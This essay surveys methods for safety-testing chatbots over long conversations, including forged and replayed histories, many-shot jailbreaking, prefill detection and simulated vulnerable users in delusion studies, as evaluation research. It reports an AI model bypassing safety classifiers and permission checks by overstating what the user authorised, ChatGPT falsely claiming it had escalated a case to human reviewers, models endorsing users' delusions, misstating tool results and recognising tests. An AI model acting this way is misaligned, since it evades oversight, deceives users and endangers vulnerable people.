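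Refusal rates are even less informative about harm that nobody asked for. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models. But when Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found that Mythos 5.1 had, in rare cases, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it had started other agents with permission checks switched off. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task, so there was no harmful request to refuse. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so even a test that reproduced the same working conditions would need about 30,000 outputs to have a good chance of producing one.

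## Can a forged or replayed history replace a real conversation?

To see how a model replies at turn 100, a tester can either run the first 99 turns or supply them as a ready-made history. Running them takes 99 replies from the model and 99 messages from a simulated user, generated in sequence because each depends on the last. A ready-made history needs only one call, and the model reads it once instead of rereading it at every turn. The tester can also start where trouble is likely, such as just after the assistant has endorsed a delusion, and can give every model the same starting point.

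Because a chat model works only from the text it is sent, it responds to a forged history exactly as it would to the same text from a real conversation. But the text is rarely the same. Let f(h) be the probability that the model's next reply is a failure after history h, and let π(h) be the probability that a real conversation with this model arrives at h. The real failure rate at that turn is the sum over all histories

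Σ π(h) f(h)

A tester who takes histories from another source, where h turns up with probability q(h), measures

Σ q(h) f(h)

Since f is the same in both sums, all the error comes from q, which contains histories that the target model and its users would have produced more often, less often or never.

### Hundreds of invented examples

A many-shot prompt is a block of invented exchanges in which an assistant goes along with requests it should refuse, followed by the request the tester cares about. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to jailbreak all five models compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

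The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply, so a smaller value means the reply is more likely. C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is the floor, however many examples are added. If C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the probability of a harmful reply is about 1 in 22,000 with one example, 8% with 16 and 54% with 256.

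Models also learn harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found that this learning follows the same kind of power law, and they take that as evidence that similar mechanisms drive in-context learning and the attack. Larger models learned faster from both harmful and harmless examples. Ordinary safety training raised C but left α unchanged, so it only delays the failure. In the example above, doubling C to 20 means the attack needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability.

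These results are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported a defence that classified and modified prompts before they reached the model, and in one case it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on examples of the attack can lower α substantially, contrary to the 2024 result. If α fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, 256 examples would achieve only what 16 did before. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that frontier models now resist plain harmful examples, though they can still comply when the task takes a different form.

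It is also unclear how much the content of the examples mattered. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled up to 128,000 tokens of context in open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Success depended mainly on the total length and much less on the number of examples. It peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. On the Llama models, harmless examples and meaningless dummy text often worked as well as harmful examples or better. The main experiments also included an instruction that pushed the model towards harmful answers. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. Without a control that uses filler of the same length, a tester can't tell whether a long forged history worked because of its content or its length.

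A block of examples is a poor substitute for a conversation. Anil and colleagues put their examples in random order, and a tester could reorder them without changing the test much. The pupil's argument about whether 91 is prime would make no sense if shuffled, because each message answers the one before it. A many-shot prompt also lacks a user who grows upset, an earlier answer that commits the model on the question at hand, and a series of small refunds that adds up to a large one. The method tests whether a model copies a pattern of behaviour, which is only one of the ways a long history can cause failure.

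### Taking over from an older model

Prefilling with real conversations avoids much of this artificiality. Anthropic's self-harm test used conversations that people had with older Claude models and shared anonymously through the feedback button. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91% when it took over these conversations, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1.

These figures estimate f(h) for a particular group of troubling histories. They don't measure how often a newer model would get into such a history by itself, and Anthropic doesn't present them that way. Suppose 2% of one model's sensitive conversations go wrong and it recovers 91% of the time. About 0.2% of its sensitive conversations would stay wrong. If 20% of another model's sensitive conversations went wrong and it recovered just as often, that share would be ten times as large, yet both models would get the same score on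 the prefilling test.

Anthropic expected prefilling to be the harder test, because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Prefilling was much harder for Opus 4.1, and slightly harder for Sonnet 4.5, than holding the whole conversation. Opus 4.5 did slightly better when it took over a conversation from older models than when it held the whole conversation itself. The two tests used different scenarios, so this gap may mean little. Opus 4.5 may also have found it easy to drop the older models' approach because it would never have taken that approach itself.

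Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, and the results look quite different. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the small Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, sometimes more than users liked. It used a broad set of older conversations for this test without selecting the bad ones, so some may have needed little correction. When an automated auditor held long conversations with the same models from the start, all three scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions.

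A model that rarely starts misbehaving on its own can still fail to stop when it is given a history in which the misbehaviour is already under way. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model engaged in less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefilled histories.

### Replaying real traffic

If the histories come from a random sample of ordinary use, the results can also say something about how often failures happen. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe in five steps:

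1. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company isn't yet tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The result is a forecast.
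5. After the release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

Suppose someone has a twelve-turn conversation about insomnia with GPT-5.2, and their seventh message is sampled. GPT-5.4 receives that message and the first six turns, including GPT-5.2's replies, and writes its own seventh reply. The grader judges only that reply. The user never sees it, and turns 8 to 12 are not used.

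The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, programmers' own applications, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours and compared the simulation's forecasts with those based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The simulation's forecasts had the correct direction in 12 cases (92%), and those based on the Challenging Prompts did in 7 (54%).

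Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where that collection recorded no failures for any of the models and so predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7, a much less striking lead. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly moved, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

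Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 15 times in 100,000 replies would be about 10 or 22. The company doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, the most careful of the three tests, were well off:

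| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
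| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row is the largest miss, off by a factor of 21. The simulation forecast a steep fall in a behaviour that tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only three. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were not reliably better than that assumption, and they came closer on only 11. They did better on larger changes, coming closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers froze these forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, but after the model's release, because they had improved their software in the meantime.

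Despite such misses, the method is already in regular use. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 include forecasts of disallowed content based on representative user traffic.

### Replies that look like ordinary use

Replay has a clearer advantage over invented tests on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from a test. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, covering scheming, cheating, programming and mathematics, the rate was at least 98.9%. The model seemed to recognize these tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

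GPT-5.2's private reasoning showed the same difference. It contained remarks about being tested for good behaviour in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of the scheming tests. The broader category of any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model appeared in 0.12%, 0.076% and 61.9% respectively.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. The results therefore show that replayed traffic looks like real use to the model, but not whether a model would detect that a different model had written the earlier replies.

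### The version that outsiders can run

Only a developer has access to its own recent traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll tried the same procedure with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with private data.

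The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for histories that are two to three years old. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of the two sources, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misstating tool results or claiming to have finished work, as for the other behaviours.

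The histories in WildChat are also very short. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, when Sheahan and Carroll compared models from four companies on 10,000 of these conversations, their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models over many turns, across the 11 models that appeared in both. They suspect that both methods may mostly be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up or follows instructions badly. That would fit the earlier evidence that short tests are better at ranking models than at predicting how often long conversations fail. An OpenAI model did the grading and may have been biased toward OpenAI's models.

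### When another model wrote the history

Replaying one model's conversations to another can overstate or understate the second model's failure rate. Suppose a new chatbot fails half the time once the history contains an endorsement of a delusion, and once in 1,000 replies otherwise. The old chatbot's conversations contain such an endorsement 10% of the time, but the new one's would contain it only 1% of the time. Replaying the old conversations gives a failure rate of 5.1%, while the real rate will be 0.6%. If the new chatbot's conversations would instead contain an endorsement 10% of the time and the old one's only 1%, the replay gives 0.6% when the real rate will be 5.1%, understating it by a factor of more than eight.

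Users add to the second problem because what they write depends on the model's earlier replies. Suppose a man tells the old model that his neighbours are sending him signals with their porch lights. It asks a few gentle questions, and by turn 6 he is talking about his poor sleep. The new model would have agreed with him at turn 2, and he would have come back with more signals. A tester who replays the old conversation up to turn 6 gives the new model a calm question about sleep, which it answers well.

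Williams and colleagues measured how much this matters by having GPT-5.4 reply to histories from GPT-5.2's conversations and to histories from its own, using the same software for both. GPT-5.4's own histories contain its earlier replies and the messages of users reacting to them. If the difference between the two sets of replies had been the only source of error, the largest error on any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Most of the bigger errors, including the 21-fold one, came from differences between the test software and the real service. The researchers suspect a sampling process that didn't match the one used in production, and they have since fixed it.

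They also report that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. Both findings suggest that a borrowed history introduces fairly little error into average rates over ordinary traffic, at least between neighbouring versions of the same model.

However, this is weak evidence about late failures. The published account gives neither figures for the multi-turn experiments nor the number of turns they covered. An average over all replies can also hide a large change in a few of them. If a behaviour becomes ten times as common after turn 30, but only 1% of the sampled replies come that late, the overall rate rises by just 9%. That rise is too small to detect with forecasts that are typically off by a factor of 1.5. A developer could check the forecasts for late turns by sampling only those turns and reporting the error at each depth.

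The simulation underestimated emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, two of the behaviours most likely to depend on a long relationship with the user. It forecast a slight fall in both with GPT-5.4, but both rose. We would expect this if the new model's own replies had been drawing users in, but it is weak evidence, because the forecasts for made-up facts and harassment were also too low and the mismatched software may have affected all of these forecasts.

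Controlled experiments give better reasons to doubt that regenerating a single reply is enough. In Li and colleagues' Turn Surgery, changing one earlier reply often improved the final answer. Borrowed histories can instead cause failures, since some of the models Menon and colleagues tested drifted from their goal only after they were given another model's bad run.

### Do models notice forged turns?

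Models react differently to their own writing than to other models' writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave each of five open models its own answers and answers from the other four. They measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it splits its prediction equally between two tokens. Every model was more certain when reading its own text. The entropy gap was 0.1 to 0.4 per token in models with around 70 billion parameters and practically absent at around 2 billion. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants showed no gap.

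The same study tested inserted openings that conflict with what the model was about to write. When Llama 3.1 70B is asked to think of a food, it chooses one before it writes a word. When the researchers forced it to start with a different food, its later predictions became less certain. If asked, it could often report that someone else had written the opening. It seemed to do this by comparing the text with the intention it had formed while reading the question, because the reports stopped when the researchers altered that stored intention to match the text. G. and Lindsey conclude that behaviour after an inserted opening isn't the same as natural behaviour. However, they tested models well behind today's strongest, and they measured certainty rather than harm.

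In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this recognition changes what a model does. They used harmless preferences so that ordinary safety training wouldn't interfere. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then forged a reply that took the opposite side and observed what the model did next. They also asked the model directly whether it had written its earlier replies.

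Claude Opus 4.5 identified the forgery in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of forgery, and never disowned an untouched reply. Forged earlier turns, which matter most for long conversations, were the hardest to spot. The model still often went back to its real preference. In 28% of the cases with a forged earlier turn, it said the forged reply was its own but then gave the opposite answer. A tester who searches transcripts for remarks about tampering would miss all of these cases.

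A mismatch in style made Claude models more likely to say that the text wasn't theirs, while a mismatch in opinion made models more likely to abandon the forged position. Polishing the style of a forged history would therefore make it harder for the model to detect but wouldn't stop the model from returning to its usual behaviour. In a safety test, that return looks like a successful recovery, but a model that had really talked itself into endorsing a delusion might be much less ready to drop it.

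When researchers replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, and they did so rarely. When asked directly, several models distinguished replaced turns from originals well above chance. Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of ranking a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one. Stronger hints raised Opus 4.5's detection of forged private reasoning to 95%, but such warnings also made models disown text they had actually written more often.

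Detection results are hardest to interpret in the tests where they matter most. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the transcripts in which an assistant had behaved very badly. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, so they couldn't check how often it would have denied writing those. On programming tasks, Opus 4.6 denied that nearly all the runs were its own, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a run as theirs if it had succeeded.

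Some of the apparent skill came from the testers' own tools. The software that reloaded GPT-5.2's transcripts had added hidden formatting marks to the assistant's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these marks as a reason to think the text came from elsewhere, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. A tester can catch such faults by saving some of the target model's own conversations, reloading them through the same software and comparing the model's next replies with its original ones.

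## How do simulated users reveal harm to vulnerable people?

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks later let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyse the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how, over nearly a month, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and an energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

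Another failure came after the delusion had ended. Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. It said it would escalate the conversation for review, then that it had manually triggered an internal flag, and a few hours later that human reviewers would treat the case as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can do none of this. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, they explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A test that ends once the model endorses a delusion can't find these false claims, because they arise only with a user who has stopped believing it.

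### What harmed users' logs contain

Press reports call such episodes "AI psychosis". Many researchers prefer the term "delusions" because most known cases lack the hallucinations and disordered thought of a psychotic illness. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Participants came from a survey and a support group, and journalists had already reported on several of them. The logs contain 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person, spread over many conversations.

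The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A language model then checked every message against each code. Its labels on 560 messages agreed with the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.57 versus 0.61).

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained some marker of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When they disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. They may keep people talking, or they may become more likely as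 a conversation goes on, and the researchers don't claim to know which.

All 19 people had come to harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions. Without logs from heavy users who stayed well, we can't tell whether 80% is unusual or typical of how these chatbots wrote to everyone. GPT-4o also wrote about 90% of the chatbot messages, so the patterns may be largely specific to that model. The logs are more useful for deciding what to test for than for measuring risk.

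The number of people affected is even less clear. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people a week if there are 900 million users. But delusions also occur in people who never talk to a chatbot, and the estimate doesn't separate cases that a chatbot caused or worsened from cases that coincided with its use.

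### Building a vulnerable user

*AI induced psychosis: a shallow investigation* describes an early simulated user of this kind, from a 2025 test called Spiral-Bench. The model Kimi K2 played a curious "seeker" who gradually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. Later designs specify more, usually a persona, a plan for what to disclose and when, a series of worsening stages, and a rule for how the user reacts to the chatbot.

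The man who believes that his neighbours signal to him with their porch lights, for example, might be a night-shift worker who has recently moved to a new town and lives alone. He mentions poor sleep in his first message and the lights a few turns later, but says that he no longer answers his sister's calls only if the chatbot asks about his family. His stages run from curiosity to certainty to a plan to confront the neighbours. He changes the subject if the chatbot suggests a doctor and brings more evidence if it agrees with him.

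*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on 40 news reports, court documents and personal accounts of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Claude Opus 4.6 recombined features of those cases into 30 personas, so that none could be traced to a real person, and a co-author with clinical training reviewed them. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) used the writing of 1,166 Reddit users who each had at least 100 posts in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. For each user, a small model, GPT-5-nano, received five of that person's posts and an instruction to reply in the same style.

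*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents the persona as a network. The nodes are things such as fear, avoidance, missed work or a tight chest, and the arrows show which of them trigger or reinforce others. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One trained model builds the network from a short description of a patient, and another speaks as the patient. During training, the first model tries to reconstruct the network from the finished conversation, and the speaking model earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The speaking model therefore learns to behave as the network implies without reciting it.

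The network also sets the disclosure plan by marking 1% to 16% of its connections as hidden at first. A patient might describe the missed work from the start but recognise the fear behind it only when a question brings it out. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) handles disclosure more simply, with two versions of each story. In the explicit version, the user openly states the delusion and the harmful intention. In the implicit version, the user asks for something that would look ordinary from anyone else. For example, someone who believes that a higher power wants them to give up everything might just ask for help closing a savings account.

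Each story has four phases of three turns each. The user is lonely or curious at first, then starts to see patterns, then becomes certain and relies on the chatbot alone, and finally proposes to act. A clinician wrote every user message in advance, so the messages don't change in response to the chatbot. If its reply at turn 5 might persuade a real user to call a friend, the scripted user still continues at turn 6 as though it hadn't.

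Adaptive users avoid that problem, but they need rules. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test with simulated teenagers, a model writes each of the teenager's messages based on the stage of the story and the chatbot's last reply. The teenager can accept or resist a limit only if the chatbot has set one. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests medical chatbots that decide how urgently someone needs care, using simulated patients who reveal symptoms gradually and play them down. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly raised an emergency warning, then withdrew it after the patient made light of the symptom without adding any medical fact.

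In a study by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher rather than a model played the user, "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man talking to GPT-5.0 Instant. The role-play was based on published cases and advice from psychiatrists. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot had agreed to interpret his odd experiences using the theory that reality is a computer simulation. By turn 116, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious, and Lee believed that he could edit reality. The researchers then tested other models by giving them none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by one of 16 test messages.

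| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Length | Does the user react to the tested model? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A clinician, in advance | 12 turns | No | 8 |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, with 30 personas | 16 turns | Yes | 6 |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | GPT-5-nano, imitating Reddit users | 34 turns | Yes | 3 |
| Li, Narang and colleagues | A model trained on psychological networks, as 42 users | Long, partly prefilled | Yes | 3 |
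| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher | Up to 116 turns | No, only to GPT-5.0 Instant | 5 |

All of these simulated conversations are short compared with the real logs. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which simulates people in a suicidal crisis, used 20 turns because most of its trial conversations had converged by about turn 15. Conversations with real people may not converge that early, because someone whose life is changing from week to week keeps having new things to disclose, while a persona with a page of background runs out.

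### What the models did

The choice of model mattered more than anything else in these tests. Au Yeung and colleagues scored each reply from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (agrees with it or adds to it). Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 and GPT-5 0.42, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.34. In Aquilina and colleagues' test, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. Nicholls and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant much safer than GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. Li, Narang and colleagues also used simulated users and got a consistent ranking for the three models they tested, with Opus 4.5 safest and GPT-4o riskiest. However, they used Nicholls and colleagues' scoring, so the two results are only partly independent.

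Averages can hide how a model fails. Across all eight models, Au Yeung and colleagues report a mean score of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.88. The mean is close to the score for a neutral reply, but a spread that large is possible only if most replies fell at the extremes. Together, the two figures imply that about 44% of replies challenged the delusion, 22% neither confirmed nor denied it, and 35% endorsed or amplified it.

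Models did worse when the user only hinted at the danger. They also suggested help less often when the danger was financial ruin, isolation, or harm to property or other people than when it was self-harm. Developers have probably trained models most heavily on explicit talk of suicide. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested outside help.

Aquilina and colleagues isolated the effect of delusions by running every persona twice, once as a distressed user with delusions and once as an equally distressed user without them. Both versions began with the same calm opening, and in the last four turns the user disclosed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. OLMo 3 7B pointed the user towards help at least once during those turns in 66% of the conversations without delusions and 22% of those with them. For Qwen3 30B, the figures were 37% and 11%.

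These models recognised the distress but failed to act on it. When the researchers made them rate it before replying, they recognised at least moderate distress in the last four turns almost as often with a delusion as without one. Confirming the user's beliefs in earlier replies may be part of the reason. In conversations with a delusion, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer suggestions of help (−0.44), whereas without a delusion the correlation was mildly positive (+0.26). The researchers call this "narrative debt" and present it as a hypothesis, since a model that readily accepts premises may also seldom suggest help.

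The clearest late failure in this test appeared after the user disclosed thoughts of harm, when the odds that a model would suggest help were only about 0.63 times as high with a delusion as without one. While the user was only mildly distressed, they had been 1.62 times as high, so anyone who stopped the test at turn 8 would have concluded that delusions make models more careful. These figures pool six models, and the stronger ones did not show this reversal. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested help in 67% of conversations at the first sign of distress and in practically all of them by turn 8.

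The researchers also varied how quickly the distress grew and found almost no effect. But all three schedules reached the dangerous stage at turn 13, so the test can't show whether the model would have replied better to the same disclosure at turn 3. The failures may have appeared late only because the danger came late.

Nicholls and colleagues can separate the two because they sent the same test messages after 0, 50 and 116 turns. The three riskier models tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more likely to intervene, often by using the existing relationship and taking responsibility for earlier replies so that Lee wouldn't feel betrayed. A short test would have understated both the danger of the risky models and the capability of the safe ones.

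This rests on one conversation with one invented man, and another model had written the assistant's half. Opus 4.5 usually disowns very bad transcripts when asked about them, so distancing itself from Anima might have been easier than correcting a delusion that it had itself helped to build. The August 2026 study *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* objects that Lee's adaptive script was poorly controlled and that his delusion was not about the AI. The first objection is fair, although the script adapted only while the researchers were creating the history, and every tested model then received identical text. The second seems overstated, since Lee's chatbot had a name, claimed to be conscious and helped him collect evidence.

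Shimgekar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise posts from the delusion-related forums, then used it to score the language of every turn from 0 to 1 in simulated users' conversations with GPT-5, Llama 8B and Qwen 8B. Over the 34 turns, scores rose for simulated users based on people from those forums, with an average increase of 233% relative to matched users from forums on topics such as cooking and physics. The matched users' scores stayed level or fell.

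The comparison between the two groups shows that the user's background matters, but not that the chatbot drives the climb, because GPT-5-nano could have made its own character more extreme with any partner. In a further experiment, the climb shrank substantially when the chatbot's replies took the current score into account, which is better evidence that the replies make a difference, at least within the simulation. The forums also include some for people who feel detached from reality or who daydream compulsively, and neither is a delusion.

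### Replaying the conversations of people who were harmed

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat logs instead of simulated users. The researchers cut the transcripts of 18 people into windows of up to 20 messages and selected 589 that contained behaviour linked to delusions. For each user message in a window, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that message and writes its own reply. A judge model checks the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. The researchers then discard the reply, so the next user message follows the original chatbot's reply.

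| Share of replies with the behaviour | Delusional content | Romantic or similar attachment | Helping with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot replies | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

Every tested model did better than the original replies on these measures, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose the windows for their bad replies, so even the same model should do better on a second try. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, did improve. Its second attempt is the fairer baseline, and Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1% delusional content) did worse than that, even though GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer, larger or more deliberate models did not consistently improve on related models. In its private reasoning, one Qwen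 model often justified going along with the user by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

To test the effect of length, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation in front of the window. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also produced delusional content more often and discouraged violence less often. Each additional 100 messages still added about 4 percentage points of delusional content and about 6 of attachment after the researchers controlled for how often the behaviour had already occurred in the chatbot's earlier turns. They controlled for this because a longer history could raise the rates by containing more bad replies to imitate. Flattery and active help with harm did not measurably change.

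This is the most realistic evidence available that length itself weakens safeguards, because it uses vulnerable people's own words. But 350 messages is less than 2% of the average participant's log. Nobody can thoroughly anonymise histories that long by hand, so the researchers don't release them, and other testers can't repeat the part of the study most relevant to late failures. Anonymising may also have left clues in the shorter windows, because the software sometimes gave people full names with professional titles in casual chat.

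As with any replayed history, a good score doesn't show how rarely a model would start such a spiral itself.

### Testing the product that teenagers use

Most of these tests send text straight to a model, so they leave out the standing instructions, stored memories of earlier chats and filters that a company adds in its app. Because testers almost never use the ordinary chat window, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared it with direct access to the model in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Moore, Mock and colleagues suspect that missing instructions and memory partly explain why GPT-4o's replies on a second attempt differed from its original ones.

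The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tests a finished product. It comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, is a set of filters, instructions and parental controls for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on teenagers' accounts shortly before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards.

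They rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers in crisis to help in more than one in four cases where it should have. It still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person, but it refused explicit sexual role-play. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that he recommends teenagers not use it.

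The dispute with OpenAI is mainly about the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute takes this to mean that alerts depend on the account's history rather than on how serious a message is. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI's objection that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". The report also notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

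OpenAI's objection could explain the pattern, because an account with weeks of history has also had weeks for the controls to become active. The institute confirmed that its accounts were in the teenage mode, but that doesn't prove the alerts were working. To tell the explanations apart, a tester could link a new account to a parent, use it only for homework for several weeks, and then send one alarming message. The result would support OpenAI if the parent received an alert, and the institute if not. The objection is much weaker for the missed referrals, which concern what ChatGPT wrote to the teenager and don't depend on a parent's settings.

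A parent whose child writes something alarming in the first week may not be notified. This safeguard may work only after an account has a long history, so a test with new accounts can't show whether it ever works.

### What only real people could show

No ethics board should allow researchers to have people with psychotic illnesses talk for weeks to a chatbot they expect to confirm those people's delusions, although that would be the direct experiment. Trials with patients are possible when researchers expect a benefit. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. But we can't infer the effects of a month alone with a general-purpose chatbot from that result.

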